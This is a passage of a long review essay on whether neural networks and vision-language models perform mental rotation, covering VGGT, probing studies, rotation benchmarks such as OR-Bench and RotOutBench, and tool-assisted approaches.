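In their discussion, Khazoum and colleagues make a narrower claim, which holds up better. They call theirs a first neural model that compares Shepard-Metzler objects across viewpoints, captures what people do when they can turn the objects, and partly explains their response times. None of the earlier models did all three, and nobody had compared such a network's turns with those people made by hand.

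Another neural model is a more direct rival because it explains the slope differently. *Unsupervised Representation Learning Facilitates Human-like Spatial Reasoning* describes a model with a fast stage, which converts each object into a compact representation, and a slow stage, which gathers evidence about whether the two representations match. The evidence builds up faster when the representations are more similar. Two views 20° apart have more similar representations than two views 160° apart, so the model reaches a decision about them sooner. Its response time therefore rises with the angle, although it never rotates anything.

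## Can a network match human judgements without rotating anything?

If a model can slow down at larger angles without turning anything, a slope in response times is weaker evidence that people turn things. Lakshminarasimhan and Conwell built the model in *Unsupervised Representation Learning Facilitates Human-like Spatial Reasoning* (2021) to find out how much of the slope could come from perception alone. Its representations come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns by trying to reconstruct the image from them. The time it takes to compare two objects depends on how close their lists are:

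decision time = evidence needed ÷ (constant × proximity)

A generic autoencoder was enough to reproduce human response times. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the shape of the curve depends on how quickly proximity falls as an object turns. Suppose a response takes 1 second at 0° and 4 seconds at 180°, including half a second for everything other than the decision. The decision then takes seven times as long at 180° as at 0°, so proximity must fall to a seventh of its starting value. The path it takes to get there matters a great deal:

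| Angular disparity | Proximity needed for a straight line | Time on the straight line | Time if proximity falls evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1 s | 1 s |
| 60° | 33% | 2 s | 1.2 s |
| 120° | 20% | 3 s | 1.7 s |
| 180° | 14% | 4 s | 4 s |

To produce a straight line, proximity has to drop by two thirds in the first 60° and then level off. The proximity between pictures of block figures might well follow this pattern, since two views 60° apart already have little in common and turning the figure further can't make them much less alike.

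Proximity can determine the speed of the decision but not the answer. Two views of one object 180° apart may look less alike than an object and its mirror image at the same angle, yet the right answer is "same" for the first pair and "mirror" for the second. Cooper's experiment, in which people imagined a polygon turning and then saw a test shape, is also hard to explain with this model. People were about equally fast at all 12 orientations, as long as the test shape appeared at the orientation the imagined polygon should have reached. If they had compared the test shape with the polygon as they first saw it, they should have been slower when the test shape was turned further from that original orientation.

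Lakshminarasimhan and Conwell conclude only that the way people perceive objects may do much to limit how fast they can reason about space. Their model shows that a slope can arise without rotation, but not that people's slopes arise this way.

### Finding the odd object out

The most accurate network to match people without rotating anything step by step does a slightly different task. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used trials with three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object. The task is to find the odd one out. The objects include chairs, cars and abstract shapes without names. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total.

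The network is VGGT, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VGGT: Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*. It takes from one to hundreds of images of a scene and estimates where each camera was and how far away the point shown in each pixel is. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and runs in a single pass, usually in less than a second. An existing image model, DINOv2, first converts each image into a set of features. VGGT's own 24 layers then relate the parts of each image to one another and to the parts of the other images.

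Bonnen and colleagues did not train VGGT on their task. They used a number that it produces anyway, its confidence in each depth estimate. During training, the network pays a penalty for every pixel, which in simplified form is:

penalty = confidence × error − α × log(confidence)

Here α is a fixed positive number. Lowering confidence reduces the penalty for an error, but the second term adds a penalty that grows as confidence falls. The total penalty is smallest when confidence equals α ÷ error, so the network's best confidence halves when the expected error doubles.

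Depth is easier to estimate when the same point appears in two images. Two views of one object should therefore produce higher confidence than views of two different objects. Bonnen and colleagues give VGGT the three images two at a time and average its confidence over the pixels. Suppose the pair A and A′ scores 9, A and B score 5, and A′ and B score 4. The pairs containing A average 7, those containing A′ average 6.5, and those containing B average 4.5, so B is the odd one out. With three images, this method always picks the image missing from the most confident pair.

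VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2 28.5% on a normalised scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In a choice among three options, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% of answers correct. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant across the 21 sets of trials.

DINOv2's low score shows that the features VGGT starts from are not enough alone, at least with the simple method Bonnen and colleagues used to compare them. DINOv2 was also at a disadvantage because it processed each image separately, while VGGT could look for matching points across two images. Training on several views doesn't guarantee human accuracy either. Bonnen and colleagues tested three other networks of VGGT's kind, and none reached it.

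Whether VGGT manages this without rotating anything depends on what counts as rotation. One of its outputs is a map of where each pixel in every image lies in space relative to the first camera. To produce this map, the network has to work out the change of viewpoint and, in effect, undo it. But it does the same amount of computation for a change of 20° as for one of 160°, and nothing in its design makes it pass through the angles in between. Its attention, which shows which parts of the images it relates to each other, suggests that it matches parts. In the example trials that Bonnen and colleagues examined, the middle layers linked a point on one view of a chair to the same point on the other view. This is close to the alternative that Gureckis described, in which a person compares parts and relations instead of turning the object.

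### Does the network take longer when people do?

VGGT was also less confident on trials that people found hard. Bonnen and colleagues measured how far its confidence in the matching pair exceeded its confidence in the other two pairs, then sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest.

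Response times are harder to compare, because VGGT runs all 24 layers on every trial. As a stand-in for time, Bonnen and colleagues used the "solution layer". At each layer, they compared the features of the images and picked the image least similar to the others. The solution layer is the first layer at which this choice is correct and stays correct in every later layer.

People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer. Average response times for groups of trials ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds, and their correlation with the solution layer was 0.796, where 1 is a perfect straight line. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for the network's confidence, to check that the layer was not just another measure of difficulty, the correlation was 0.159. This was still statistically significant but accounted for only about 2.5% of the remaining variation in response times.

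The two figures also differ in what they compare, so they don't establish that difficulty explains most of the first correlation. The first compares averages, apparently for 19 groups of trials. The second seems to compare single trials, since a correlation as weak as 0.159 would need about 1,500 data points to reach the reported level of significance.

Sorting trials into groups, or binning, strengthens a correlation because averaging cancels out much of the random variation in single trials. Suppose the correlation across 1,500 single trials is 0.159, and we divide them into 19 groups of about 80. Averaging over 80 trials cuts the unexplained variance to an eightieth, so the correlation between the group averages would be about 0.82, slightly above the one that Bonnen and colleagues report. Binning alone could therefore produce the whole gap, and we can't tell from these two numbers how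 much difference controlling for confidence made. The solution layer predicts well which kinds of trials are slow on average, but it is a poor guide to how long people will take on any particular trial.

Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match may reflect the same trials being hard for both people and VGGT, rather than a shared method. They note that people move their eyes from image to image and collect information as they go, while VGGT processes everything in one pass and at equal sharpness. They also relate response time to VGGT's layers, not to the angle between the views, so their results don't show whether VGGT reproduces the straight-line relationship between angle and response time that made mental rotation famous.

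### Learning from several views

A year earlier, O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) had tested what a network needs to match people on a similar task. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, they showed 200 people an object and asked which of two other images showed it from a new viewpoint. The wrong choice was always another object of the same category, such as a different chair. People were right 89% of the time. Ordinary networks trained to name what is in a photograph scored about 70%, where guessing would score 50%.

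They then trained three types of network on 30,565 objects from 13 categories, with 50 views of each. There were two versions of every type. One only ever worked with a single view at a time, while the other had to connect different views of the same object. All were then tested on new objects from the same categories:

| Type of network | Single views | Several views |
|---|---|---|
| Light field network | Below 60% | 89% to 93% |
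| Convolutional network | Below 60% | 86% |
| Autoencoder | Below 60% | 78% |

A light field network turns an image into a description of an object from which it can calculate the colour of any ray of light passing through the scene. It can therefore draw the object from any camera position. For the matching task, O'Connell and colleagues compared the network's descriptions of the images and chose the more similar one, without having the network draw anything. The network had to produce new views during training, but in the test it used a representation that had become similar across views.

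The light field network's successes and failures on individual trials were also the most like people's. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that building three-dimensional structure into a network makes it more human-like, but they acknowledge that this network differed from the others in its training task as well as its design.

The network's abilities did not extend far beyond its training. Every type of network did markedly worse on cars, planes or chairs when that category was left out of the training set. On smooth abstract shapes with odd protrusions, the best network was right 64% of the time and people 65%. But the network and people agreed on individual trials no more than chance would predict, so similar accuracy can come from different methods.

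Bonnen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that earlier models matched human accuracy only on objects from their training. That result with abstract shapes counts against the claim, as does the success of Khazoum and colleagues' model on new members of its one family of objects. But VGGT covers a much wider range. It learned from whole scenes instead of 13 categories of object, which fits O'Connell and colleagues' suggestion that larger training sets might close the gap.

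### Mirror images are a different test

Neither of these tasks requires telling an object from its mirror image, as Shepard and Metzler's did. An odd object usually has a different shape, so a person or network can reject it because an arm is too long or a bend is missing, but a mirror image has the same arms and bends as the original. A representation that leaves out handedness could therefore get every odd-one-out trial right and still have to guess on mirror trials. Conversely, a system made for one family of block figures, like Khazoum and colleagues' network, may succeed on mirror trials but be useless for comparing chairs.

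VGGT might be able to reject mirror images, since no camera movement turns an object into its mirror image. But parts of the two can look very similar, and we can't tell from VGGT's score on odd objects whether it would detect that they don't fit together. Khazoum and colleagues' model could do the mirror task without rotating anything, but only after training on pairs labelled with the right answers.

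In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested whether general image networks contain the information needed for the mirror task. They drew block figures of five to nine cubes and made 20,000 pairs for each version of the task, half of them mirror pairs. They passed each image separately through a network and recorded the activity at every layer. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activity for both images to label the pair "same" or "mirror". If the probe succeeds on pairs it has not seen, that layer must contain information about handedness in some form.

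They tested four families of network in three sizes each. The first was trained to classify photographs, and its layers were the least useful. Classifying objects is easier when differences in their orientation are ignored. The other three families, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, did better. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels to give similar outputs for different crops and distortions of the same image.

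Most networks did best in their middle layers and worse towards the end. Mason and colleagues also followed the activity in DINOv2 and DINOv3 as one figure turned through 360°. In an early layer the activity formed no clear pattern, but in a later one, where the probe succeeded, it traced a smooth loop. Views at similar angles produced similar activity, so the networks had become roughly equivariant without being designed to be.

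These successes came mainly from an easier version of the task, in which the viewpoint moved around the figure but stayed at the same height. The version closest to unrestricted mental rotation let the viewpoint change freely in three dimensions. Only one of the 12 networks, the largest DINOv3, showed any ability to solve that version, and only around its 18th layer. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates the results.

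The probe also contributes to the result, because it learns the task from thousands of answers. Its success shows that a layer contains usable information, but not that the network uses it. DINOv2 scored low in Bonnen and colleagues' study, but that comparison used no probe and may have missed information that the network contained.

Mason and colleagues point out that accuracy fell as the viewpoints moved further apart, and compare this to the rise in human response times. The resemblance is loose, because people in the 1971 experiment took about four times as long at 180° as at 0° but still made few errors overall. A network with a fixed number of layers can't take longer over a hard pair, so it makes more mistakes.

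### Must three-dimensional structure be built in?

Khazoum and colleagues built rotation into their network, and there is a theoretical argument for doing so. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether an ordinary network can see some things at every angle and conclude that other things stay the same when they turn too. A child faces a similar problem, because it can hold a toy at any angle but rarely sees a wardrobe upside down. (Deny is also one of Khazoum's co-authors.)

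The first experiment used handwritten digits turned to eight angles, 45° apart. Each network was trained on nine of the digits at all eight angles, and on the tenth at every angle except upright. If it had learned that turning a digit doesn't change which digit it is, it should have recognised the tenth one upright. Three common types of network did far worse on the left-out images than on ordinary test images, and training them for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

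The explanation comes from a mathematical approximation that treats a network's layers as infinitely wide. Such a network labels a new image by its similarity to the training images, and its architecture fixes in advance what counts as similar. An upright 5 will get the right label if it resembles a 5 tilted by 45° more than it resembles other upright digits. Perin and Deny derive two conditions for success. The classes must differ enough from each other, and the training angles must be close enough together. Neither condition requires the network to understand rotation. An upside-down 4, for example, may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, and training on rotated images of other digits does not correct this.

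In this theory, a network is guaranteed to extend a symmetry to new cases only if its design makes it invariant to that symmetry. Such a design is possible for shifts of a flat image but hard for rotations of a solid object, which do more than rearrange the pixels in its picture. Perin and Deny therefore expect ordinary networks to do even worse on rotations in depth than on rotations in the picture plane. They add that the theory does not cover networks whose measure of similarity changes as they learn, and that very large datasets may be enough in practice.

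VGGT looks like a counterexample. Wang and colleagues gave it a fairly standard architecture with almost no assumptions about three-dimensional space, yet it recovers the shapes of objects it has never seen. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) examines whether VGGT represents geometry internally. A point in one photograph can only appear along a particular line in a second photograph, which depends on where the two cameras are. A 3 × 3 matrix describes this rule for all points. From about the 12th to 14th of VGGT's 24 layers onwards, a probe could recover the matrix from the network's activity, although nobody had trained the network to produce it.

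VGGT learns to predict the positions and lenses of the cameras, which determine the matrix, so finding the matrix in the later layers is not very surprising. The more informative finding is that it appears in the same layers where the network matches points between images. Bratulić and colleagues disabled parts of the attention and found that the geometry depends on this matching. VGGT therefore does more than recall typical shapes, although it does some of that too, since it filled in matching points without evidence when part of a scene was hidden.

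VGGT conflicts with the theory less than it seems to. Perin and Deny trained their networks only to identify the digit in each image, with no information about which images showed the same digit turned by 45°. VGGT was trained on sets of images of one scene, together with the true depth and camera positions, so its training data showed how each change of viewpoint affects an image. Perin and Deny note that methods which pair an image with a transformed version of itself do extend rotations to new kinds of object, at least to some degree.

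VGGT also fails in much the way we would expect from the theory. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave it pairs of views of simple cube stacks and checked whether it found the right rotation between them. VGGT was right at every angle when the stack turned left or right, as if on a turntable. It failed at most of the angles beyond 90° when the stack tipped forwards or backwards, and at most of those beyond 30° when the stack turned in the picture plane. It found the right rotation for 41 of 80 pairs from a mental rotation test.

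Hayashi and Hirata blame the training scenes, which are nearly all upright. A network that had learned rotation in general would do equally well whatever the axis. People in the 1971 experiment took about equally long for turns in depth and in the picture plane, whereas VGGT is perfect at some turns in depth but fails after a modest tilt of the picture. Newer networks may do better. *SpatialArena* (2026), a comparison of networks that reconstruct scenes, gives VGGT 74.6 points for estimating depth in video and its successor, VGGT-Ω, 96.5. But estimating depth more accurately in upright scenes would not necessarily help with a stack of cubes lying on its side.

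### What babies can do

Psychologists have a similar dispute about how babies learn. Nativists hold that babies need some inborn knowledge of objects and space to learn the rest, while empiricists hold that general learning from rich experience is enough. Bonnen and colleagues regard VGGT as support for the empiricists because its designers didn't build geometry into it.

VGGT shows that such wiring is not necessary to match human accuracy on this task. It is weaker evidence about how babies learn, because much of what nativists would build into the learner is in VGGT's training targets. For every image, VGGT learned from the correct distance to each visible surface and from the camera's position in one shared coordinate system. A baby gets only rough equivalents from having two eyes and feeling itself move, and has to work out that these signals are about a single stable space. Bonnen and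 colleagues acknowledge both differences.

Evidence on how early mental rotation appears could narrow the possibilities, since a very young baby has had little time to learn. In a typical experiment, babies watch a video of a block figure rotating back and forth through 240° until they lose interest. They then see the figure and its mirror image, both from angles within the 120° that the video left out. Both views are new, so if babies look longer at one than at the other, they must have noticed a difference between the two.

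In such experiments, 5-month-old boys looked longer at the mirror image and 3-month-old boys looked longer at the familiar figure, while girls of both ages looked at the two about equally. Researchers count a preference in either direction as a success because they think babies prefer what is new only after they have finished taking in what is familiar. That may be right, but it also makes a positive result easier to get. About half of the later studies on babies under a year old found an advantage for boys, and the rest found no difference. A baby that looks at both figures equally may still be able to tell them apart, since it may find both interesting.

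Experience with objects seems to matter. In one study, 6-month-olds told the figures apart only if they had handled the object beforehand. In another, 9-month-olds looked longer at the mirror image if they could crawl or were keen to explore toys with their hands. The rest looked longer at the familiar figure, which suggests they could tell the two apart but found the task harder. Both results fit the idea that babies learn how objects look as they rotate, partly by handling them. But crawling babies may just be more mature overall, and babies can hardly pick anything up at 3 months, the age of the earliest positive results. Even success at 3 months would not prove that the ability is inborn, because by then babies have spent months watching people and things turn.

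We also don't know whether these experiments measure mental rotation. In Aubret and Triesch's simulations, a simple recognition strategy passed some of them. We can't tell from looking times whether a baby who notices the mirror image has turned the figure in its mind or matched its parts, as VGGT does.

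## How well do vision-language models judge rotated objects, and where do they fail?

VGGT compares views of an object without putting its answer into words. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so people can simply ask it how far an object has turned. If the answer is wrong, there are at least three possible reasons:

- **Encoding:** the model's internal activity contains too little information about the angle.
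- **Transforming:** the model has taken in the object and the size of the turn, but can't work out what the object would look like afterwards.
- **Readout:** the right answer is present in the model's internal activity, but the model writes something else.

The wrong answer can look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. For example, better vision would not help a model whose only problem is readout.

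### Products on a turntable

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about photographs of real products, such as sofas. A camera photographed each product every 5° as it turned on a turntable, so the researchers knew the exact angle between any two pictures. They excluded products that look much the same from every side, such as round vases, and kept 73. All rotations are about the vertical axis.

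The study tested 12 models on eight tasks. The strongest was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and nine small open models, which anyone can download. Five people each answered 628 of the questions.

| Task | Guessing | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
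| Is the turn less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is it under 60°, from 60° to 120°, or over 120°? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine listed angles is it? | 11.1% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| How many degrees is it (no list)? | 11.1% | 23.7% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Which photo shows a named side, such as the left? | 33.3% | 54.4% | 75.9% | 100.0% |
| Which of two pairs has the larger turn, or are they equal? | 33.3% | 41.7% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
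| Which photo shows the object after a given turn? | 25.0% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

The last task is the closest to mental rotation. The model gets one photo and an instruction, such as to imagine the object turning 150° clockwise, and chooses the result from four photos of the same object. GPT-5.4 was right 37.5% of the time and people 87.2%. The task is easier than Shepard and Metzler's in one respect, because no wrong option is a mirror image. The researchers also left out photos of an equally large turn in the opposite direction, so a model could find the answer without using the word "clockwise".

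Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the models can detect whether an object has turned but not how far. Even the first claim is generous, because the two photos are identical when the object has not turned. A model only has to detect whether the photos differ, which requires no knowledge of rotation.

The identical pictures also raise the scores for judging angles. In the question with nine listed angles, each angle, including 0°, is the correct answer equally often. Four of the 12 models scored exactly 22.2%, or two ninths, which is what a model would score if it recognised identical pictures and answered "90°" to everything else.

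The question with three ranges uses the same pairs of photos. A model that recognises the identical pairs and guesses on the rest would score:

1/9 + 8/9 × 1/3 = 40.7%

The 12 models averaged 40.5%, so as a group they showed no sign that they could tell a small turn from a large one. GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 53.1%. If it got all the identical pairs right, it got about 47% of the others right, compared with 33% for guessing.

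To get these scores, the researchers told the models to reply with a single letter or number and cut them off after 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a separate test, they let three of the small open models reason in writing first. Two models' average scores changed by less than one point, and the third's fell by 3.3 points. These results are weak evidence about larger models trained to reason at length.

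### Ninety degrees by default

People also found exact angles hard, but their errors were usually small, such as confusing 30° with 45°. Wang, Cai and colleagues looked closely at three of the small models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Although nine angles were listed, between 91.8% and 99.6% of these models' answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, which were correct for only a third of the questions. The researchers call this canonical-angle collapse.

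The models answered "90°" to between 67% and 75% of all questions. Those answers were right 12.9% of the time, barely more often than if the models had given them at random. The models were not rounding to the nearest of the three angles, which would have turned 30° into 0° and 150° into 180°.

When the researchers removed the images and left only the question, between 97.5% and 100% of the answers were still one of the three angles, so the preference must come largely from the text the models were trained on. People probably write about right angles and half turns far more often than about turns of 135°. Including the images changed 37% of the answers and roughly doubled the accuracy, from 11.1% to between 22.2% and 24.7%, but nearly all of the improvement was at 0°, where the pictures are identical.

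The newer GPT-5.4 showed a milder form of the problem, choosing one of the three angles 68.9% of the time and 90° only 28.7% of the time. GPT-4o chose one of the three 82.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 98.4%. The range of 91.8% to 100% in the paper's abstract covers only the three small models.

### What the models encode but don't use

To find out whether the small models had failed to detect the angle or only failed to report it, the researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity. Some probes used the difference between the two photos' activity in the part of each model that processes images. Another used the final internal state, from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. The scores below run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The last column, calculated from the mix of angles in the questions, shows what a probe could score by detecting only whether the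 photos were identical.

| Task | Image-processing part | Just before the answer | Noticing identical photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 98.0 to 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Which of three ranges? | 28.0 to 30.2 | 15.4 to 31.5 | 11.1 to 16.7 |
| Which of nine angles? | 15.0 to 20.1 | 13.0 to 15.7 | 12.5 |

The probes did little better at predicting the exact angle than a system that only detects identical photos. This suggests that the exact angle is not encoded, at least in any form that a simple probe can detect.

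For the three ranges, the image-processing part contained more information. A score of 30 corresponds to about 53% correct answers. Probes of the models' internal state just before the answer outscored the models' own replies by 17.3 to 19.2 points, although the replies relied on the same state. This is evidence of a readout failure, in which some of the information reached the last step but the models did not use it.

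The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of the task and the models were not. New probes trained on a different collection of photographs still did better than the models, by 3.7 to 26.5 points. But even these probes had learned from examples what counts as a medium turn, so the models' lack of such training may explain part of the gap.

The researchers then fed the unused information back to the models with a method they call RotationCue. A small decoder uses activity in the eighth layer of the model's image-processing part to determine whether the photos show the same object, whether the object has turned, and whether the turn is small, medium or large. A program adds these findings to the question as text, without changing the model.

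Average accuracy over the eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, above the 54.4% that GPT-5.4 scored without such help. Training Qwen3-VL-8B itself on similar data raised its average only to 51.2% and made it worse at other spatial tests.

The largest gains, of 21.8 to 28.4 points, came on the question about the three ranges, where the added text practically contains the answer. The models also improved by 8.6 to 16.8 points at comparing two turns and by 2.6 to 16.2 points at choosing the view after a turn, which is more informative. Even there, the cue may let a model answer without working out how the turned object would look. If the text says that one candidate photo is a large turn away from the original, a model can match "large" with "150°" without using the object's appearance.

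When the researchers gave the three models the correct angle range from the answer key instead of the decoder's estimate, the models scored 59.6% to 65.3%, compared with an average of 81.8% for people. Some of the remaining gap exists because a range doesn't specify the exact angle. The rest suggests that these models also have trouble using an angle once they have it.

### Reading a string upside down

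In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this more directly, using a turn of unambiguous size. They showed models a picture of a short string and asked how it would read after a 180° turn in the picture plane. For example, "6b" becomes "q9", because the order reverses and each character turns into another. Their test, RotOutBench, has 342 such strings of one to five characters.

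Seven of the nine small open models could read at least 89% of the strings, both upright and rotated. But the best model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, could predict only 6.14% of the rotated strings from the original picture. Guessing at random from the six characters in the test, with the string's length known, would get just under 1% right. The researchers did not test people.

The failure has little to do with vision. Six of the models also received the strings as typed text, and none of them predicted more than 3.22% correctly. Explaining the rule in the question didn't help either. In one example, several models turned "6b" into "b6", reversing the order without changing the characters. The models seem to fail at transforming the strings, although the task can be done without imagining a rotation, by using a list of six character pairs and a rule to read backwards.

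Wang, Liu and colleagues instead suspect that the problem lies partly in how the model turns its internal state into an answer. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, they compared the internal state during prediction with the state when the model was shown the rotated string. The two were most alike when both questions mentioned rotation. But in the last layers, the model came to favour the original string.

This similarity is weak evidence that the model had worked out the rotated string. Both states came from a picture of a few similar characters and a question about rotation, which might be enough to make them alike. To rule this out, the researchers would need to ask the same question about the original picture, as if someone had already rotated it. The failure with typed text also suggests that there was often no correct result to read out.

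RotOutBench also includes 68 pictures that show something different when upside down. The models recognised what the turned picture showed in 41% to 59% of cases, but predicted it from the original in only 9% to 26%. When they had to pick the turned version from four pictures, they scored 18% to 26%, and guessing would give 25%.

In an earlier test, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues also used strings turned by 180°. They gave 24 open models four options for each string, so guessing would again give 25%. The models averaged 26.1%, but two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B, were right about half the time.

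The average fell to 10.3% when the researchers asked what a toy monkey on the other side of the card would see. They attribute this to models repeating the camera's view. However, the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so a real onlooker there would see a blank card, or mirror writing if the ink showed through, but not the string upside down. The low score may therefore partly reflect a badly posed question.

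### Turning round in a room described in words

In April 2026, Yang, Jian and colleagues tested models with text alone in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* In their test, the observer turns and the surroundings stay still. A text might say that you see a plant, turn right by 90° and see a bin, then turn left by 90°. The model must say what you see now, which is the plant. Each text describes two to five turns, all in multiples of 90°. If the last turn leads to a direction the observer hasn't faced before, the correct answer is "unknown".

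People got every question right. The score expected from guessing is less obvious than in a multiple-choice test, but if all the possible turns are equally likely, always answering "unknown" would be right about 35% of the time.

Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70.0% without written reasoning and 96.6% with it, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.9% and 86.3%. Reasoning helps here because the model can write down which way the observer faces after each turn, so the problem becomes adding and subtracting angles. That arithmetic can't help a model judge the angle from two photographs.

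The researchers looked inside several models to see how they answer without written reasoning. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 48.7%, probes could identify the direction and size of each turn more than 99% of the time in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. Probes were much less successful at identifying which way the observer ends up facing, which the model has to calculate. They did this best in the early and middle layers, and worse after about the 20th of 28.

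To see what happens after that, the researchers changed the direction of the last turn in the text and recorded the model's activity. They then copied parts of this activity into a run with the original text. Most parts made no difference, but a few attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, affected the answer. Most were in the later layers. One attended to all the possible answers, and others attended mostly to the answer the model then gave.

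Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the viewpoint but fails to connect it with what the observer saw there, which would be a failure close to the readout stage. But the probes never reliably decoded the observer's final direction, so the model may often have failed earlier, at the transformation stage, by not tracking the turns correctly.

Some of the errors may have nothing to do with spatial reasoning. The model answered "unknown" to 65.8% of the questions, though that answer should be correct for only about 35%. Disabling one attention head that made this answer more likely reduced the share to 40.7%. The researchers suggest that the model learned this caution when its developers trained it not to make things up.

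Training can also remove much of the weakness. After the researchers adjusted only the 32 most influential heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.7%. After they trained the whole model, it scored 96.3%, but its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

### When rotation is only part of the problem

A model can also score low on a rotation question because it struggles with other parts of the task. In *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026), Rim, Long and colleagues used computer-generated stacks of boxes and cans, and asked how many of the visible objects would be hidden after a turn of 90° or 180°, among other questions. Because the answer is a number, there is no fixed score to expect from guessing.

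People were right only 46.4% of the time at 90° and 45.8% at 180°, but 82.1% of the time when they had to count all the objects in a stack, including the hidden ones that must be holding up the rest. Their accuracy was almost the same at both angles, so the hard part was probably keeping track of which objects hide which. Rim and colleagues point out that such low human scores at 90° and 180° leave little room to tell models apart.

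Current models may also fail before they get to the rotation. On the task of counting the boxes in a stack, Qwen3.5-27B scored 17.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 14.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 14.1% and GPT-5.4 8.3%. A model that can't count the boxes would get the rotation question wrong even if it could rotate the stack perfectly. As with the turning observer, training made a large difference. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's counting score rose from 2.9% to 62.6% after it was trained to work through the stack in steps and rewarded for correct totals.

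*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to the classic task, since its wrong options include mirror images. People scored 81% on its mental transformation task, where guessing would give 25%. Across all eight tasks, which also cover paper folding and abstract patterns, people averaged 80% and the best models scored below 50%. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already old when the paper was published.

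People in that study did worse on harder questions, while the models' accuracy stayed about the same. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the basic operations, rather than just struggling with complexity. They may be right, but if a model is already close to guessing on easy questions, its accuracy can't fall much further on hard ones.

### The newest models

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest models in December 2026. The results for small open models are weak evidence of how these three would perform, and even GPT-5.4 was seven months old when the OR-Bench results came out.

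Scores on broader spatial tests have risen quickly. As of June 2026, Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports scores of 93.8% for GPT-5.5, 92.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 on an 80-question test. Each score covers several kinds of spatial question, so it doesn't show how well the model handles rotation.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This is a symbolic world model. A similar method might work for block figures if the model can first read the blocks' positions from a picture, which the games don't test.

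The boldest claim about rotation-like abilities comes from OpenAI's Boris Power, who said Astra had ended people's lead in spatial reasoning. Daily News' *OpenAI Executive Claims Astra Model Closes Gap in Human Spatial Reasoning* reports his claim and an outside tester's finding of perfect results, but it gives no scores and doesn't name the tests. Running OR-Bench on the newest models, allowing more than 32 tokens per answer, would show whether they can now tell how far an object has turned.

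## Do AI systems rotate objects better when they can generate or consult images?

A vision-language model usually takes in a picture once and does the rest of its reasoning in text. If it can't work out what a turned object would look like, it might help to show it the turned object, or to have it draw one. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this:

- The model sends commands to a separate program, which turns a stored 3D object and returns a picture of it.
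- The model draws pictures itself between steps of written reasoning.
- The model produces internal visual tokens, patterns of numbers that stand in for a picture without anyone drawing it.
- A video model generates the turn frame by frame.

A model can produce images and still derive its answer from the text, so a good score doesn't show that the images helped unless changing the images changes the answer.

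### A tool that holds and turns the object

Hayashi and Hirata tried the first approach with 40 problems from SpatialViz, a test of spatial visualisation. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and asks which alternative is not a rotated version of the stack. Guessing would give 33%, and people score about 79%. The system works in a loop:

1. GPT-5.2 receives the problem and current pictures of the objects.
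2. It writes a command for one of the alternatives, such as "left:30".
3. A separate program turns its 3D model of that object by 30° and returns a new picture.
4. GPT-5.2 notes its conclusions so far, then sends another command or answers.

The program already contained the 3D models, and the researchers had lined them up by hand with the pictures in the problems, so GPT-5.2 didn't have to recover a shape from a drawing, hold it in memory or rotate it. It had to use the tool for at least five rounds, because otherwise it tended to answer immediately.

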